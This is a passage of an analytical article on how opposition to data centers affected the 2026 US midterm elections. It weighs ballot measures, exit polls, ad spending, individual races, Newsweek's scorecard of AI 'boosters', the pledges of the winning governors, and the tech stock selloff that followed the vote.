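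Other counts differ slightly, probably because some measures were only loosely connected to data centers. Ballotpedia, an online election encyclopedia, found that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ballotpedia's list includes a ban on certain battery storage systems in Emporia, Kansas, while Lundry's includes general planning rules.

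| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

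The Washington Post argued that voters had not rejected data centers and were "demanding better terms", The Week reported. The vote in Perry fits that view, but outright bans also won easily. Support was weakest for general procedures. Restriction lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

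These results are weak evidence about the races for Congress. The 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes in total, all in places where data centers were already a big enough issue to reach the ballot. Voters could also support both a ban and a Republican candidate, and exit polls suggest that many Republicans who disliked data centers still voted for their party.

### What voters told pollsters

In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. Most opponents voted Democratic, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concluded that the opposition had benefited Democratic candidates.

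But voters who opposed a local data center would lean Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed any votes, because CBS found opposition among 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans voted, all for their own party, Democrats would get 58 percent of the opponents' votes. CBS also found that Republicans predominantly voted for Republican candidates, although most of them opposed a local data center.

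Polls that asked how much the issue mattered got very different answers.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centers a factor in your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centers a factor? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
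| TrueDot, other half | Did those positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% reported an influence |
| TrueDot | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers |
| NBC, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |

Both Election Day polls found that about a quarter of voters considered data centers crucial. NBC's majority also includes voters who called them a "major" factor. Christian Britschgi's *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites that majority to argue for a large effect. But voters could name as many factors as they liked, and in the same NBC poll 90 percent named government corruption, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

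TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters on 29 October and assigned the two versions of its question at random, so the 24-point gap between 57 and 33 percent came from the wording. Lundry explains that many people will say an issue had some influence when a pollster asks how much it mattered, but say it had none when that option comes first. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low number, paid for the survey. That is a reason for caution about the 3 percent who ranked data centers first, but NBC's October poll, which asked a broader question, found the same figure.

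Even the 33 percent does not measure how many votes changed, because a lifelong Democrat can truthfully say that data centers influenced a vote they would have cast for the Democrat anyway. To measure that change, pollsters would need to interview the same people before and after the campaign.

The Associated Press reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Its poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Roughly half said the cost of living and government corruption were crucial to their choice for Congress, and four in ten said they were voting to oppose President Trump (EconoTimes, *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose*, 2026).

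### Data centers as part of the cost of living

Polls on voters' single top issue probably understate the effect of data centers, because people who worry about their power bill may answer "the cost of living". In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading concern about data centers, at 23 percent. Harm from AI and strain on the grid each drew 15 percent, and water use 13 percent. A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill.

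Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. Voters could reject a data center directly, which they couldn't do with grocery prices, and that is a good explanation for the landslides in local votes. Lundry's account also suggests that Democrats would have had a strong, though less vivid, message on prices even without data centers.

Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption" and connected data centers to both, saying that builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity. In TrueDot's survey, more people said that politicians not listening affected their vote (28 percent) than said the facilities themselves did (23 percent). Secrecy in Festus had led to the same complaint in April.

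NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Hart conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, but the advantage is plausible because Trump had spent the year defending data centers. Democrats led by only two points on handling AI in general in AP-NORC's September poll, so data centers may have been a much better issue for the party than AI itself.

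A Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers argues that ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt Republicans. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 52 percent of Republicans opposed local data centers, which put them at odds with their party's president. Some may have stayed home in November, but exit polls can't measure that because they interview only people who voted.

### How much Democrats spent on the issue

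Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one, according to figures from the political ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported by ABC News.

Newsweek puts anti-data center advertising by Democratic campaigns and their allies at only $140 million. AdImpact's total of $380 million includes Republicans, which explains part of the difference, but $140 million is still only about half of the Democratic share. AdImpact counted any mention of data centers, in campaigns "large and small", so its total could include state races and advertisements mainly about something else. Newsweek doesn't explain how it reached its figure, which may cover fewer races or only advertisements that focused on data centers.

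Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) gives a third, still lower estimate of about $60 million in spending, across 136 races for Congress and governor in which Democrats used messages about holding technology companies accountable. The group campaigns against big technology companies and published its count before the election. The report covered more than data centers, so its lower total suggests that it missed a lot of advertising or used stricter criteria for inclusion.

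Tech Oversight's argument from the number of races is reasonable. Campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, and more than 130 concluded that this one would help. The group found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech, so strategists clearly believed the issue had become useful.

Operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly, according to Reason. After the vote, an analysis posted on X found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have run these advertisements mostly in difficult states and districts, where their candidates would have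 done worse than Democrats in safe seats even if the advertisements worked.

### Ohio, South Carolina, Texas and New Jersey

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's campaign called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". One advertisement blamed Husted for $2.5 billion in giveaways to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and linked the money to a giant data center in Wood County. Brown won by about five points.

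About 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown to produce a margin of that size. Nationally, 3 percent of voters told TrueDot that data centers were their most important issue. If the share was the same in Ohio, those voters could account for Brown's win by themselves only if nearly all of them had switched from Husted, and many were surely Democrats already. Data centers could still have decided the race if they were a secondary reason for more voters, but Brown was also a former senator running in a very good year for Democrats. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, won in Ohio too.

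South Carolina was one of the night's biggest surprises. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements against "Data Center Darline". They portrayed Graham as President Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in living costs. Even this campaign, which put data centers in its nickname for Graham, also attacked her over prices and loyalty to Trump. Graham was also an unusually good target because Leading the Future spent more on her than on any other candidate in the fall.

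In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986. Tucker told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers was critical because ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water supplies. That is a believable account of what he heard while campaigning, but Democrats also won the Texas races for governor and senator, so he might have won without the issue. His explanation would be better supported if he outperformed the rest of the Democratic ticket in ranching counties with proposed data centers.

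The other two Texas winners had also campaigned on data centers. According to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium, and Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a state sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax break with school closures.

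Aronoff attributes a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district to anger at data centers. A Stockton University poll found that New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centers closer to home. They split evenly, 40 to 40 percent, on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. However, Democrats also defeated Thomas Kean Jr. in another New Jersey district. Aronoff's explanation would be more convincing if the 2nd swung further toward Democrats than similar districts without a data center dispute.

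### Comparing precincts near and far from data centers

Precinct results could provide a better test than exit polls, because they don't rely on people to explain their own votes. Researchers would match precincts near a proposed data center with similar ones farther away, then compare how much each group's vote changed between 2022 and 2026.

If, for example, precincts within five miles of a project moved 12 points toward the Democrats and similar precincts 30 miles away moved nine, the three-point difference would be an estimate of the project's local effect. The other nine points would reflect prices, Trump and everything else that affected both groups. Researchers would need to check that the two groups had moved together in earlier elections, because developers often choose rural land near power lines, and such places may have been changing politically for other reasons.

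This method would miss any statewide effect. People 30 miles away can pay the same utility and see the same television advertisements. If worry about power bills moved everyone by two points, those two points would be part of the nine that both groups shared. Finding no difference between near and far precincts would therefore rule out a strong neighborhood effect, but not a statewide one.

### Newsweek's count of defeated "boosters"

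Newsweek's five-point AI scorecard seems to provide the most direct evidence that Republicans lost seats because they supported the industry. The scorecard labels members of Congress with high scores "boosters", and the day after the election Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters.

That percentage means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which the article doesn't give. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 boosters on average, and at least 13 about 40 percent of the time. If only 60 percent were, 13 or more would turn up about 3 percent of the time, and Newsweek's result would look much more significant.

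The comparison also needs to be between members whose seats were equally hard to hold, because those in closely divided districts are the most likely to lose in any wave. If 20 boosters and ten skeptics held such seats and half of each group lost, two-thirds of the losers would be boosters, even though boosters were no more likely to lose than skeptics. The 15 in the actual election were also an early count. Democrats went on to flip more than 40 House seats, some with no incumbent running.

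Newsweek writes that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The article may have counted Graham as the third, though it mentions her campaign donations and not her score. It names Ashley Hinson of Iowa and Husted as boosters who lost Senate races. Hinson was a House member, as Scripps News' *Cost of living, corruption top issues and voters deeply unhappy with Trump* (2026) noted, so Husted is the only defeated senator Newsweek names as a booster.

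Husted is also a doubtful example, because his score was barely above the midpoint and he had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act. Roger Marshall of Kansas, whom Newsweek scored as a skeptic, also lost. Greg Abbott, Tom Tiffany and Mike Rogers lost too, though all three had turned against data centers during the campaign. Voters may not have believed them, or may have voted on other issues.

*AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) later made a broader claim from the same scorecard, reporting that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than colleagues who opposed them. But Republicans supported data centers more than Democrats did, with an average score of 3.64 compared with 1.97. Because Republicans lost heavily, almost any position that most of them held would have appeared to lose votes. A useful comparison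 would have to be between Republicans who supported data centers and Republicans who opposed them.

### What the winning governors promised

The election's effect on policy doesn't depend on voters' reasons. Of the 34 governors whose victories the Associated Press had called by 6 November, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch.

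The first number is hard to interpret because "stronger regulation" can mean anything from publishing water use to a near-ban. It is also weak evidence that voters rewarded the position, since many losing candidates held it too. The second number is more informative because twelve governors willing to stop construction is a big change from April, when no state had a moratorium and Janet Mills vetoed Maine's.

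Some of these governors will also have legislatures controlled by their own party, as Democrats gained full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. In Wisconsin, David Crowley told the Associated Press two days after the election that he was still discussing what to propose. The ideas included more disclosure of water and energy use, a requirement for community support before a project can proceed, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers.

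### Why technology shares fell

Investors reacted to the election by selling technology shares. On Thursday 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. Chip makers fell furthest, with Nvidia down 9 percent and AMD down 17 percent. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, lost $2.5 trillion in market value, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

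Investors had reason to worry that the new governors might pause data center construction. UBS analysts estimated that possible pauses put around 30 percent of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Texas was a particular concern because so much of the country's planned construction is there. The stock losses fit this explanation fairly well. Amazon and Alphabet, which would save money in the short run by building less, each fell 2.2 percent, much less than the companies that sell them chips.

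But AI shares were already falling. The Nasdaq had peaked on 6 October and fallen sharply several times from the middle of that month. Interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for smaller companies to borrow for data centers, and investors were asking whether the industry's heavy spending would pay off. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had dropped by half or more since the peak. On 5 November, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, including industries with little connection to data centers.

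The election probably set off the worst of the selling by giving nervous investors a new reason to sell. But it is impossible to tell from one day's prices how much each cause contributed, so the $2.5 trillion loss should not be attributed to the backlash alone.

The Nasdaq rose 1.09 percent on Friday, recovering about a fifth of Thursday's loss. AMD gained about 11 percent but was still about 8 percent below its Wednesday price. Dan Ives, an investment analyst known for optimism about technology shares, called the fall a buying opportunity and said the Democratic wins would not end AI construction. Some analysts had wondered whether the turmoil would delay Anthropic's IPO, but the company went public on 19 November. The offering was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so investors were still enthusiastic about AI after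 the election.

### First responses from Trump and the industry

Trump blamed the Democrats' "big Tuesday" for the market's fall, and wrote the next day that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the wealth AI could bring. He had softened his approach a little in October, when he suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to communities or residents to win their support.

The White House also postponed a 6 November meeting of its science and technology advisers, who include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

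The industry's first statements after the election used the winners' language. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Newsweek on 6 November that data centers could help make life more affordable through jobs and local tax revenue, and that developers would keep working with residents "to understand community priorities". OpenAI had published its community compact the day before. Diorio didn't say in the statement whether any company was reconsidering or delaying a project because of the election.
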